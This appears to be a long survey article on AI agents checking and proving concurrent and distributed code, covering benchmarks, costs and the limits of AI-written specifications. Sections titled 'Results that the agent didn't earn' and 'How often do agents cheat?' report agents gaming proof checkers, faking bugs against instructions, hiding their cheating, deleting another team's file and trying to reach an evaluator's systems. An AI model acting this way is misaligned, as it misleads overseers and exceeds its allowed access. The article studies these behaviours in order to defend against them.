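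For etcd, Sol proved that each term has at most one leader and that servers' logs match in the way Raft requires. It did not prove that committed entries are durable, which probably matters more to someone storing data.

Astra's three ZooKeeper proofs all concern leadership. The agent treated recorded votes and acknowledgements still in transit as claims of support for a leader, so one argument covered many different actions. Choosing the right abstraction mattered more than the amount of work. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote roughly 13,000 lines of intermediate proof for two of the same properties and failed.

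Sol and Astra together proved 35 of the 70 properties. Sol's three runs over the whole set cost $329, or about $11 per proved property, and Astra's cost $1,086. At these prices, a team could reasonably try both.

Most failures were incomplete proofs, often because the agent had not found a strong enough invariant. In one case, Astra tested an invariant for database transactions by running the TLC model checker from the starting state, and TLC found no violation. But such tests cover only states the system can reach, while an inductive proof has to work from every state that satisfies the invariant, including unreachable ones like the state in which B holds three votes.

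### Errors that the proof attempts exposed

While preparing the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems in the specifications, 35 of which now have fixes. One was in MongoDB's model of distributed transactions. The model was meant to guarantee *snapshot isolation*, under which a transaction reads the database as it stood at one moment. But the model allowed a transaction to start at two routers, the servers that forward requests, with a different read time at each.

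Suppose accounts A and B hold 100 each, and another client moves 30 from A to B. A transaction that reads A before the transfer and B after it gets 100 and 130, a total of 230. MongoDB's engineers had model-checked the specification with a single router, so TLC could not produce this case. An agent found the error, and the specification now has a fix. None of the tested AI models has proved that the repaired specification provides snapshot isolation.

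The property can be wrong as well. One property in the etcd specification, which came from Specula, required a leader to have every committed entry created in an earlier term. Raft can commit an entry long after a server creates it, so a leader elected in between may legitimately lack it. An agent showed this with a 47-step counterexample, and the team corrected the property to use the term in which the entry was committed.

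### Writing the code and the proof together

IDS, a system by Agarwal and colleagues, produces proofs about executable code, starting from a specification written by people. One of the seven specifications comes from Chapar, an earlier verified key-value store, and a formal-verification expert helped develop the other six.

A typical requirement is *read-your-writes*, which means a client that has written a value must see that write in its later reads. To meet it, each replica can count the writes it has received from each client. The client sends its own count with every read, so the replica can check whether it is up to date enough to answer.

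IDS writes the program and the proof in Rocq, which then translates the program into OCaml. Agarwal and colleagues ran the translated programs on a five-machine cluster. They also gave two ordinary coding agents the same task, with three runs for each specification. A specification counted as completed if at least two of its three runs succeeded.

| System | Specifications completed | Successful runs (of 21) | Average cost per specification | Average hours |
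|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 7 of 7 | 20 | $106 | 6.8 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 2 of 7 | 5 | $126 | 9.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 2 of 7 | 7 | $126 | 8.0 |

IDS ran mainly on Codex, so its lead over Codex comes from the procedure rather than a stronger AI model. Codex and Claude Code tended to write the whole program first and then try to prove it correct. IDS adds each piece of code together with its proof and marks unfinished parts with placeholders. Rocq can check this partial work, so the agent finds out early if a design won't work.

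A system's design can make its proof much easier or much harder. In its first attempt at Chapar's specification, IDS stored all of a replica's data in one large object. The proof had to deal with every key and every message at once, and it stalled. IDS then gave each key its own small table, and the proof split into one simple case per key. It finished in 10 hours for $148. Chapar's developers had needed 9 to 12 months of expert work for their proof.

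When Agarwal and colleagues made IDS finalize the program before starting the proof, only 4 of 21 runs succeeded. When they let it develop the program and proof together but replaced Rocq's detailed error messages with "accepted" or "rejected", only one run succeeded.

The proofs don't seem to make the programs slow. The AI-written version of Chapar's store handled up to three times as many operations per second as a published version that experts had written and proved.

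Another test shows how much the proof adds. Agarwal and colleagues asked Codex for programs without proofs and selected the best of 100 attempts for each of four properties. They then tried to break each program with difficult sequences of requests and to prove it correct. One of the four programs passed both checks when the prompt included the formal specification, and none did when it had only a paragraph of plain English. Some of these failures may not be bugs, because a program can be correct even if nobody manages to prove it.

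IDS has the best evidence so far that an AI can write concurrent code and prove it correct. But its stores are small, and their specifications don't cover recovery after a fault, or adding and removing machines while the system runs. Leaving out recovery is serious because DynamoDB's 35-step bug arose from a sequence of failures and recoveries.

### Whole codebases, but mostly sequential ones

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested the same combined task on larger programs. They converted 43 open-source codebases into Lean, another proof assistant, and wrote 2,705 properties for them. The agent had to write every function and prove every property within 90 minutes. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting completed 27 of the 43 codebases. It proved 87.3% of the properties, but the ones it missed were often the hardest, and the code could still violate any of them.

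Vero also supports the idea that code and proof should develop together. Its agents usually settled on an implementation early and then worked only on proofs, even when stuck. In five cases, an agent instead replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one and proved all 250 properties, compared with 201 when it had to use the original code.

These results provide little evidence about timing bugs. Ye and colleagues chose code that translates neatly into Lean, and they name concurrent protocols as the main type of code missing from the benchmark.

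Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A program can satisfy a security property and still lose updates, so these proofs don't show that concurrent code gives the right answers.

### Did Aria remember the proofs?

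Kan and colleagues report the largest set of AI-written proofs about concurrency. Their system, Aria, attempted the 4,257 lemmas (smaller results that other proofs build on) in Iris's four core modules. The researchers deleted the experts' proof of each lemma and had Claude Opus 4.7 write a new one in Claude Code. After a failed attempt, the agent received the error and the remaining goal, and could retry up to 30 times.

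Aria proved every lemma, 79.2% of them at the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time. Most of these lemmas are about the logic itself rather than any particular program. Aria also proved 217 lemmas from RustBelt, a project that uses Iris to show that parts of Rust's standard library are safe, including types for sharing data between threads, such as `Arc` and `Mutex`. RustBelt's proofs cover versions of this code in a simplified language, so they too are partly about a model of the code.

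The original Iris proofs have been public for years, so Opus 4.7 may have been trained on them. Kan and colleagues cut off the agent's access to the web and the project's history, which stops it from looking up a proof but not from reproducing one from its training data. They also note that, apart from trivial one-line cases, the new proofs differ from the originals. This is weak evidence against memorization, because a model could reproduce a proof's main idea in a different form.

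The best evidence for Aria comes from an unfinished project to rewrite Iris in Lean. Aria proved 72 lemmas that had no Lean proof yet, 90.3% of them at the first attempt. But the matching Coq files are public, so the AI model might have been translating arguments from its training data. A stronger test would use lemmas about a program written after the model's training data ends.

A proof the agent memorized is still valid if the checker accepts it. But memorization makes the agent's results a less reliable guide to how well it would do on a team's own new code, for which no public proof exists.

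Experts had also already broken Aria's task into manageable lemmas, which a new project would lack. The Lean version divides the material into 72 lemmas, while the Coq version divides the same material into 49. Aria proved 75.5% of the Coq lemmas on its first attempt. In TLAPS-Bench, where agents must find the intermediate steps themselves, even newer AI models failed on more than half of the properties.

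### Repairing proofs of concurrent Rust

VerusWeave tests agents on proofs about real concurrent Rust code, including locks, queues and a memory allocator. Ribeiro and colleagues removed parts of the existing proofs and asked agents to restore them without changing the code or its specification. Seventy-five tasks have a single gap or a few similar ones, and 17 are missing all the selected proofs in a module.

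Four coding agents, all using GPT-5.6 Luna, completed 56 to 64 of the 75 smaller tasks (75% to 85%) but only 5 to 8 of the 17 modules (29% to 47%). Every agent failed on the same seven smaller tasks, all of which involved atomic operations, where the proof has to connect the running code to the protocol. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later solved five of those seven.

Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes, and neither AI model is among the strongest now available, so current agents can probably do better. But the original proofs are public, and Ribeiro and colleagues can't rule out that they were in the models' training data. The agents also started with code that people had designed to be provable, unlike the code of an ordinary Rust service.

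Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *KVerus* that their AI system wrote Verus proofs for 23 previously unverified functions in the memory-management module of Asterinas, an operating-system kernel written in Rust. The kernel's developers reviewed and accepted the proofs. Some of the specifications were wrong, and people had to correct them before the proofs could succeed.

### Outside the proof

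A proof can succeed even when the specification is wrong. With IDS's final audit switched off, an agent once submitted a store that never applied writes, because its check for whether to apply one always returned "false". Such a store can't show clients inconsistent data, so the theorem was true and Rocq accepted the proof. The specification lacked a liveness property, such as one requiring that a write eventually takes effect. Other ways to pass a checker without doing the work, such as adding a false assumption, need separate safeguards.

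Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the same point about an example from Anthropic. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe the Claude Agent SDK's code in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells verification work, but the argument is sound.

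Trying to prove code correct can still reveal bugs that a strong AI reviewer misses. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the company's account of its own product, reports that verifying high-risk parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked.

Even a proof about every interleaving may leave out weak memory behaviour. Researchers have extended RustBelt to cover it, but VerusWeave leaves it for future work.

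The best evidence on what goes wrong outside a proof comes from human-written systems. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that researchers had proved correct: IronFleet, Chapar, and an implementation of Raft built with the Verdi framework. Of the 16 bugs they found, 11 were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the clients, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

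In Chapar, for example, a duplicate packet could break the consistency the proof was supposed to guarantee, because the proof assumed the network code never delivered a packet twice. In the Raft system, a crash during an update to the saved snapshot could lose data.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on their study and looked specifically for bugs in the protocols themselves, but found none. The proofs apparently worked within their limits. IDS's stores also depend on code outside the proof, including the translation to OCaml and the software that carries messages between machines. If an agent writes this code too, a team should test it with duplicate packets, failed disk writes and crashes. A toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built to test the boundaries between proved and unproved code could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

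## Can checks written by AI be trusted?

When an AI-written check reports a bug, people can trust the report once they have replayed the bug in the real code. A clean result deserves much less trust, because it depends on the property, the model and the limits of the search, and an AI may have chosen all three. Planted bugs, audits and files that the AI can't edit make a clean result more meaningful, but none of them reliably catches a requirement that the AI misunderstood, so a person still has to review what the check requires. Much of the research on weak specifications covers programs without concurrency, so it is only a rough guide to timing bugs.

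### Why a found bug is easier to trust

Suppose an agent reports that two clients can hold the same lock at once, and supplies a test that reproduces the problem on the real servers in nine steps. An engineer can run the test, see both clients write to the file and decide whether that matters. The engineer can do this no matter who found the steps or how accurate the agent's model is otherwise.

If the agent reports no violations, the engineer has no counterexample to run. TLC prints the same message when the code is correct as it does when the property, model or search was inadequate.

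People usually notice when a property is too strong, because it raises false alarms. When Cheng and colleagues compared Specula with simpler agents, Claude Code reported five false bugs working alone and two with the standard TLA+ tools. All seven were in libspdm, a library for authenticating hardware devices. In one case, the agent's invariant assumed a certificate check that the protocol doesn't guarantee. Anyone who investigates such an alarm can find the mistake, but an invariant that is too weak raises no alarm.

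### True but useless

In the earlier shared-counter example, two threads each add 1 to the counter. The table shows whether each of four properties holds for the correct program and for three broken versions.

| Property | Correct program | Lock removed | Threads finish without adding | Threads wait forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The counter never exceeds 2 | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| If three threads have finished, the counter is 3 | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
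| If both threads have finished, the counter is 2 | Holds | Violated | Violated | Holds |
| Both threads eventually finish | Holds | Holds | Holds | Violated |

The first property is true but useless here, because a lost update makes the counter too small, never too large. The second is trivially true because its condition never applies with only two threads. The third detects the missing lock, but a program that never finishes also satisfies it, so the team needs the fourth as well.

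AI models do write properties this weak, as many of the passing specifications in TLA+-Bench showed. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example from ordinary Java code. A method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The AI-written specification required only that a lowercase letter produce some capital letter, so turning "b" into "Q" would have satisfied it. It allowed any result for a capital letter, and it ruled out valid inputs such as "~". The verifier OpenJML still reported no errors, because the method satisfies the specification.

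Specifications in established projects can be weak too. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) examined 794 real-world programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against conditions written beside it. They inspected some of the suspicious cases by hand and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

A weak specification matters more when an AI is optimising against it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training an AI model by rewarding it when the Dafny verifier accepted its code. Some tasks had specifications so weak that a program returning the same value for every input passed. Other tasks included a helper function that already did the work, and the model just called it. The verifier correctly accepted the code each time, because the code met the specification.

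### One misunderstanding in every file

Suppose a requirement reads "a user may have at most five open sessions", and the service runs on three servers. An agent takes this to mean five sessions per server. It writes code that enforces that limit, along with a model of the code and an invariant that no server has more than five sessions for the same user. TLC explores every interleaving and finds no violation, but a user can have 15 sessions open.

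Trace validation would pass because the code and the model agree, and a machine-checked proof could also succeed. Planting a bug that allows a sixth session on one server would violate the invariant, which would make the invariant look sound.

Agents that infer properties from code are especially exposed to this problem, because an invariant inferred from faulty code may encode the fault as intended behavior. In Specula, the agents cited the code or its comments as evidence for 87% of the invariants, and cited documentation or published literature for only 20% (an invariant could have several sources). Specula still found many bugs, partly because code is often inconsistent. For example, one function may protect a value that another leaves unprotected. A mistake repeated throughout the code is much harder to infer from the code.

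### Results that the agent didn't earn

Reward hacking means passing a check without doing what the check was meant to ensure. It can be hard to distinguish from a weak check. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that retrieved only the opening of an article, claimed that the article confirmed its answer and passed. The paper calls the pass unearned but doesn't count it as reward hacking, because nothing showed that the agent was exploiting a known weakness in the grading. A team can't rely on such a result, whether or not it counts as reward hacking.

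Agents can game proof checkers too. While working on TLAPS-Bench, Cheng and colleagues saw agents add assumptions, rely on unproved steps and interfere with the checker itself, so they built three safeguards.

1. **Read-only goals.** The model and the properties are in files that the agent can't change. In its own file, it may add definitions and intermediate results, but the system rejects any new assumption. The agent can therefore choose how to prove the property, but can't change what it has to prove.
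2. **Tracked dependencies.** The system records which intermediate results each proof uses. If the main proof relies on result A, and A relies on an unproved result B, the system rejects the main proof. Without this, a proof could pass because every step that the checker looked at was valid.
3. **Grading in a clean environment.** The system copies only the agent's proof file into a fresh container, an isolated workspace with the original task and unmodified tools. Anything the agent did to its own copy of the checker is left behind.

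These safeguards deal well with the cheating that Cheng and colleagues saw, but they don't strengthen a weak property. People also still have to trust the checker, which can have faults. For example, TLAPS expanded one kind of nested definition incorrectly, and the researchers had to rewrite part of MongoDB's specification to avoid this.

A team that uses model checking should keep the list of failures and the size of the search in read-only files, along with the properties. Otherwise, an agent could get a clean result by removing a type of failure, reducing the number of machines or stopping the search early. The agent still has to edit the model, and it may distort the model to fit the recorded runs. Checking the model against the invariants, as Specula does, exposes such distortion only if the invariants are strong enough.

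An agent can also fake a bug. When Specula ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the stage where it tries to reproduce them in real code. The agent correctly gave up on 33. For the other six, it forced the running system into an illegal state, which its instructions forbade, so that the bug appeared real. Claude Opus 4.8 had the same instructions and never did this.

A replay is convincing only if the test uses events that could really happen, such as requests, delays and crashes. An engineer should run the test on a clean copy of the code and check that it doesn't write directly to the system's internal state. This is much easier than checking the agent's whole model, because the test is usually short.

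### How often do agents cheat?

Cheating rates vary widely between AI models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was using.

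Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 AI models 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for example by searching the web for published solutions. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating. Four models cheated more after a warning.

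Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable test either. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that every model it examined cheated in its hacking tests. The models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

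None of these rates applies directly to verification. Hacking challenges offer shortcuts, such as published answers, that a team can block when an agent is writing a proof. The closest figure comes from TLAPS-Bench, where only 15 of about 2,000 failed attempts broke the rules against changing the task, and some of those may have been accidents. But the agents could run the same checks before submitting and see that such a change would fail, so the low rate probably reflects the safeguards more than how agents would behave without them.

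Verification may in some ways invite more cheating. In AISI's most striking case, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the AI model persisted to the point of running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. An agent told to prove a false property, or to make a check pass when the code has a bug, is in a similar position. The easiest option may be to weaken the property, and no proof checker will flag that change.

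Even at a rate of 0.8%, a team that runs 500 checks a week would get about four dishonest results. The choice of AI model matters, but a team shouldn't rely on it to prevent them.

### Planting bugs to test the check

The most direct way to test a check is to break the code on purpose and see whether the check fails. This is called *mutation testing*, and each broken version is a *mutant*. The three faulty counter programs in the table are mutants. To create mutants of a distributed system, a team could remove a lock, skip a version check, or send a reply before the data is on disk.

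MutDafny automates this with 40 kinds of change. If the verifier still accepts a mutant, the specification may be too weak, but the change may also be harmless. For example, removing a lock from data that only one thread uses makes no difference. Someone therefore has to look at the mutants that survive.

For the Java method that swaps letter cases, Spec-Harness describes a test that counts how many of 33 mutants the specification rejects. The count can rank two specifications, but it doesn't show how to repair the weaker one. *SpecRL* (2026) has an AI model propose plausible wrong answers, such as a result that is off by one, instead of changing the code. It scores the specification by the share of these answers it rejects. Engineers could test an invariant for a lock the same way, by listing states that should never occur and counting how many the invariant rejects.

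*DafnyCert* (2026) goes further and tries to prove that a specification is strong. A successful proof is good evidence, but a failed one doesn't show that the specification is weak, because the verifier may be unable to complete a proof about a good specification. DafnyCert therefore has a separate procedure for certifying that a specification is weak.

The larger the share of planted bugs a check catches, the more a clean result lowers the risk that the code has a bug. Suppose 20% of an agent's changes contain a serious timing bug. If the check catches none of them, the risk after a clean result is still 20%. If it catches 60%, the risk falls to about 9%, and if it catches 95%, to about 1%.

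Measuring how well a check detects bugs takes a fair number of planted bugs. A check that catches 20 out of 20 probably catches at least 86% of bugs of that kind, since a less effective check would catch all 20 less than 5% of the time. But planted bugs may be easier to detect than real ones, so old bugs whose fixes the agent hasn't seen are better test material. The team should also hide the planted bugs from the agent that writes the checks, since it could otherwise write properties that detect only those bugs.

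Mutation testing seems to give the most benefit for the effort of all these defences. It doesn't require trusting the agent, and coding agents can make the mutants easily. However, there seem to be no published results on how well it works for AI-written checks of concurrent code, and it can't expose a misunderstood requirement.

### Audits and separate agents

An audit looks for trivial solutions after a proof has passed. In IDS, the system that writes key-value stores with their proofs, the audit also checks that the proof is complete and that the program has the expected interface. When Agarwal and colleagues switched it off and audited the results only afterwards, successful runs fell from 20 to seven out of 21. One failure was the store that never applied writes, though other runs may have failed for different reasons.

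IDS solved 176 of 189 smaller programming tasks with or without the audit. Those specifications may have left less room for trivial answers. A program that does nothing can often satisfy a database's consistency rules, so auditing matters more there. A simple audit can check whether each action in the model ever happens, whether the condition in each "if" property is ever true, and whether a program that does nothing would pass.

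Using separate agents for the code and the checks prevents the coding agent from adjusting a property to suit its own code. The other agent may also read the requirement differently. If one writes "five sessions per server" and the other writes "five sessions in total", a person can decide which is correct before release.

But the two agents may make the same mistake, especially if they use the same AI model or if the second agent reads the first one's code. The second agent should start from the original requirement. No published study seems to show how often a second agent working this way catches errors in concurrent code. Until one does, agreement between two agents is weak evidence that they have understood the requirement.

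### How well do people review specifications?

People have to catch the remaining misunderstandings, and the evidence on how well they do this is discouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge specifications for a robot playing capture the flag. Each specification was a set of rules about where the robot could go and when. Participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could follow them.

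Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve specifications, and when one allowed the robot to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Approving a specification that is too weak is the worst kind of error for oversight.

Experience with formal methods helped somewhat, but participants who had it tended to be overconfident. People were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Translating the formulas into English or showing them as a decision tree made no significant difference.

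This study probably makes review look worse than it would be for a good TLA+ specification. Only 13 of the participants were familiar with formal methods, none had built the system, and the formulas combined several time limits. `OneWorker`, the one-line rule that at most one client works on a file, is much easier to understand. But trained people make mistakes too. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) examines misconceptions about a widely used logic for describing behaviour over time. According to Siu and colleagues' summary of that research, students and researchers often made mistakes translating English into the logic but did well translating the logic into English. This is some reason to have an AI write the formula and a person explain what it means.

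A short specification is therefore necessary for human review, but a reviewer's approval of it isn't enough. Reviewers should also see examples of what it allows. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) develops this idea for people who know what they want but can't write it in logic. A program starts with many possible specifications and shows the person a sequence of events. The person labels the sequence acceptable or unacceptable, and the program discards every specification inconsistent with that label.

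For the session limit, the program could show an example in which a user has three sessions on each of the three servers. A reviewer who says nine is too many rules out the "five per server" reading without looking at a formula. This works only if the program covers both readings, so the reviewer should also be able to add their own examples, particularly past failures.

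## How much AI-written code could these methods cover?

A large company could probably check all of its services with risky concurrent logic about once a month, but its experts could not review a check of every change. They would run out of time well before the company ran out of money or computing time. This estimate depends heavily on assumptions, because there seems to be no published figure for how much AI-written code involves concurrency.

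### How much code does AI write?

Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code and that its engineers then review it. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Google sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to publicise a high number. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports a share of at least 65% at Snap. It also reports that Meta's target for the first half of 2026 was for 65% of engineers in some teams to write more than three quarters of their code with AI.

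The share of code that AI writes across the industry is unknown, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In a Sonar survey of 1,149 software professionals, respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

Counts of AI-written code on GitHub vary widely. Most are based on pull requests, which are proposed code changes. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 110 million pull requests in September 2026 began with an AI agent's draft. That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. But Amplifying (2026) sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests around December 1 and found visible signs of an agent in only 17.8%. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) gives 10% for a million open-source projects in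 May, up from 2% the previous October.

GitHub can probably detect agents that leave no public trace. Outsiders can't see private projects and have to rely on marks such as a line naming the agent as co-author. For both, the number of pull requests is only a rough measure of how much AI-written code is in use, because a pull request may be one line or a thousand, and many never reach a running system.

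How much AI-written code is concurrent depends on the definition. Almost every web service handles several requests at once, so a broad definition would include nearly everything. A narrower one includes only code that takes locks, shares changeable data between threads, retries requests that change something, or coordinates several machines. If we guess that 2% to 15% of new code meets the narrower definition, and AI writes 40% to 75% of new code, then AI-written concurrent code makes up roughly 1% to 11% of all new code.

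### An estimate for 1,000 services

Suppose a company runs 1,000 services and checks the risky ones with an AI system like Specula. A service counts as risky if any of its own code meets the narrower definition, so the share of services that count as risky is higher than the share of code that meets the definition.

Specula's median check took 3.7 hours and cost $57 in AI fees. Checking larger systems with several modules took about 10.6 hours and cost about $190. The only published figure for human review is the 1.5 hours that people spent on the two GCC barrier bugs, so the table covers review times from half an hour to three hours.

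| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services with risky logic | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) | 500 (50%) |
| Checks per service per year | 4 | 12 | 52 |
| Total checks | 200 | 2,400 | 26,000 |
| AI fees per check | $57 | $57 | $190 |
| **Total AI fees** | $11,400 | $136,800 | $4.9 million |
| Computing hours per check | 3.7 | 3.7 | 10.6 |
| **Machines running all year** | 0.1 | 1 | 31 |
| Review hours per check | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
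| **Total review hours** | 100 | 3,600 | 78,000 |

Suppose the company sets aside 20 large machines, $1 million a year for AI fees, and five experts who can each spend 1,000 hours a year on reviews. The middle case uses 5% of the computing time, 14% of the money and 72% of the experts' time. The high case needs about one and a half times as many machines, five times as much money and nearly 16 times as many experts as the company has set aside, so the five experts could review only 6% of its checks.

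At $57 a check, $1 million pays for about 17,500 checks. The experts' 5,000 hours would run out before the money unless each review took less than 17 minutes. The company could move money from AI fees to salaries, but review also costs more. If an expert costs $150 an hour, a 1.5-hour review costs $225, about four times the $57 in AI fees.

The middle case leaves out the time needed to decide what each service must do. At two days per service, that adds 3,200 hours in the first year and brings the total to 6,800, more than the five experts have. The company would then have to start with its most important services or check less often.

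The cost figures come from open-source projects of 2,000 to 95,000 lines, most of which implement agreement protocols. According to Cheng and colleagues, the AI fees depended more on a system's complexity than on its size. Checking one module of CometBFT, which keeps copies of a blockchain in agreement, generated 1.9 billion states. An ordinary business service would probably be cheaper to model, but its required behaviour may be much less clear. Rechecking a service after a small change might also cost less, though nobody seems to have published figures.

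Related work also suggests that people are the bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Agents made coding more productive, but output rose by less than the productivity gains would suggest, because code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's AI models had found more than 29,000 possible security flaws in open-source software, but people had been able to review only about 6,000.

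### Finding bugs faster than people fix them

Repair may take more time than review. Specula found about five bugs per project, so a first pass over 200 services could find 1,000. If each takes a day to fix, the repairs would take about 8,000 hours, more than twice the year's review time in the middle case. But developers who are not verification experts could do much of this work.

Security flaws show how large the gap between finding problems and fixing them can become. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, and Anthropic lists many of the results in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by the security company VulnCheck, which found that in early November 2026 the ledger had 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the projects' maintainers.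 VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total had grown by nearly 12,000 findings since September, while the number marked as fixed had grown by 15.

The count from VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, makes repair look slower than it was. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws that maintainers had released fixes for, including the 217 VulnCheck counted. By these two counts, between 4% and 12% of the reported flaws had been fixed.

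False alarms add to the work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November, according to VulnCheck, the curl project had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed the other nine.

The Glasswing findings are security flaws of many kinds, and the maintainers are often volunteers. A company can assign paid staff to fix its own services, and a timing bug with a replayable failure takes less investigation than a bug described in a written report. Repair should therefore be faster than in Glasswing, but the company still has to plan for it before it starts searching for bugs.

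AI can write many of the fixes, but they need checking too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious security flaws. Both had a low success rate. Their patches often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models probably do better, but the same mistake is easy to make with a race condition, because adding a short delay can make the failure rare without preventing it. A team should rerun the whole check on each fix. The ZooKeeper researchers did this, and model checking rejected four proposed fixes.

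### What resists checking

The estimate assumes every risky service can be checked, which is too optimistic. For some services, nobody has decided what the correct behaviour is. Suppose a customer cancels an order while a warehouse worker is packing it. The company might refund the customer at once, wait for the parcel to come back or refuse the cancellation. A model checker can list every possible sequence of events, but that doesn't determine which policy is correct. An agent might infer a policy from the code, but the code may only reflect an earlier agent's guess.

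Outside services are also difficult to cover. A team can replace a payment provider with a simulated one, but the simulation contains only the failures that someone thought of. If the real provider sometimes charges a card after reporting a timeout and the simulated one never does, the tests won't reveal that a retry charges the customer twice. Adding real failures to the simulation helps, but only after they have happened.

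Frequent code changes make old results unreliable. If checks run monthly, a bug that an agent adds the day after a check can go undetected for weeks. Checks that run on every change can still become outdated if nobody updates the properties when the requirements change. For example, a company that raises its session limit from five to ten has to change the invariant as well as the code.

Checking performance requires other methods, because most of the specifications described so far have no clock and can't show whether a request takes 50 milliseconds or 100 seconds. A simulator has a clock, and it could show that retries keep a service overloaded after a short fault, if the simulated clients retry the way real ones do. But its results depend on the delays its developers chose, so load tests on real machines are still necessary.

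### Comparing the methods

These entries are rough judgements based on the cases already described, most of which involve human-written code.

| Method | Set-up effort | Cost per change | Strength of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled scheduling | Hours, if good tests exist | Minutes of machine time per test | Replayable failures. Some schedulers also guarantee a minimum chance of finding a bug that the test can trigger |
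| Simulation with injected faults | From a week for one component to a redesign of the whole system | Minutes to hours of machine time | Replayable failures across several machines, but no guarantee about untested seeds |
| Faults in a live cluster | Often weeks of expert work | Hours on several machines | Failures on real disks and networks, but harder to repeat |
| Model checking a design | Hours with AI help, or weeks by hand | Small, unless the design changes | Covers every state within the chosen limits, but says nothing about the code |
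| AI-written model compared with the code | Hours, and about $57 to $190 per system | Up to the same again, plus review | Bugs reproduced in the real code, but a clean result is weak evidence |
| Machine-checked proof | Hours to days with AI for a small system, or up to a year by hand | Hard to predict, because a small change can break the proof | Covers every interleaving and often any number of machines, but only for the stated property |

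Controlled scheduling is the best place to start when a service's tests already use several threads, because it needs no new specification. Simulation makes more sense for services that keep data on several machines, where crashes and lost messages matter as much as thread order. Proofs are worth the effort for small, rarely changed components that many services share.

### Writing less concurrent code

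A company can also reduce the amount of code that needs these checks. For example, if a service enforces the limit of five sessions per user across three servers and each server keeps its own count, the servers need a protocol to agree on the total. If every login instead goes through one database, a single transaction can count the user's sessions and add another only if there are fewer than five. The database then handles simultaneous logins, so the service needs no locks of its own.

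However, the database must use a strong enough isolation level. Under snapshot isolation, two logins that start at the same time could each count four sessions and add one, leaving the user with six. Serializable isolation prevents this by ensuring the result is the same as if the logins had run one at a time in some order. Many databases default to a weaker level, so the team should set the level in a shared library rather than leave the choice to each agent.

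*Workflow engines* do something similar for jobs with several steps, such as charging a card, reserving an item and sending a receipt. The engine records each completed step and continues from that record after a crash. If it crashes after the charge but before recording it, it will repeat the charge. The payment request needs a unique identifier so that the provider can recognise the repeat and ignore it.

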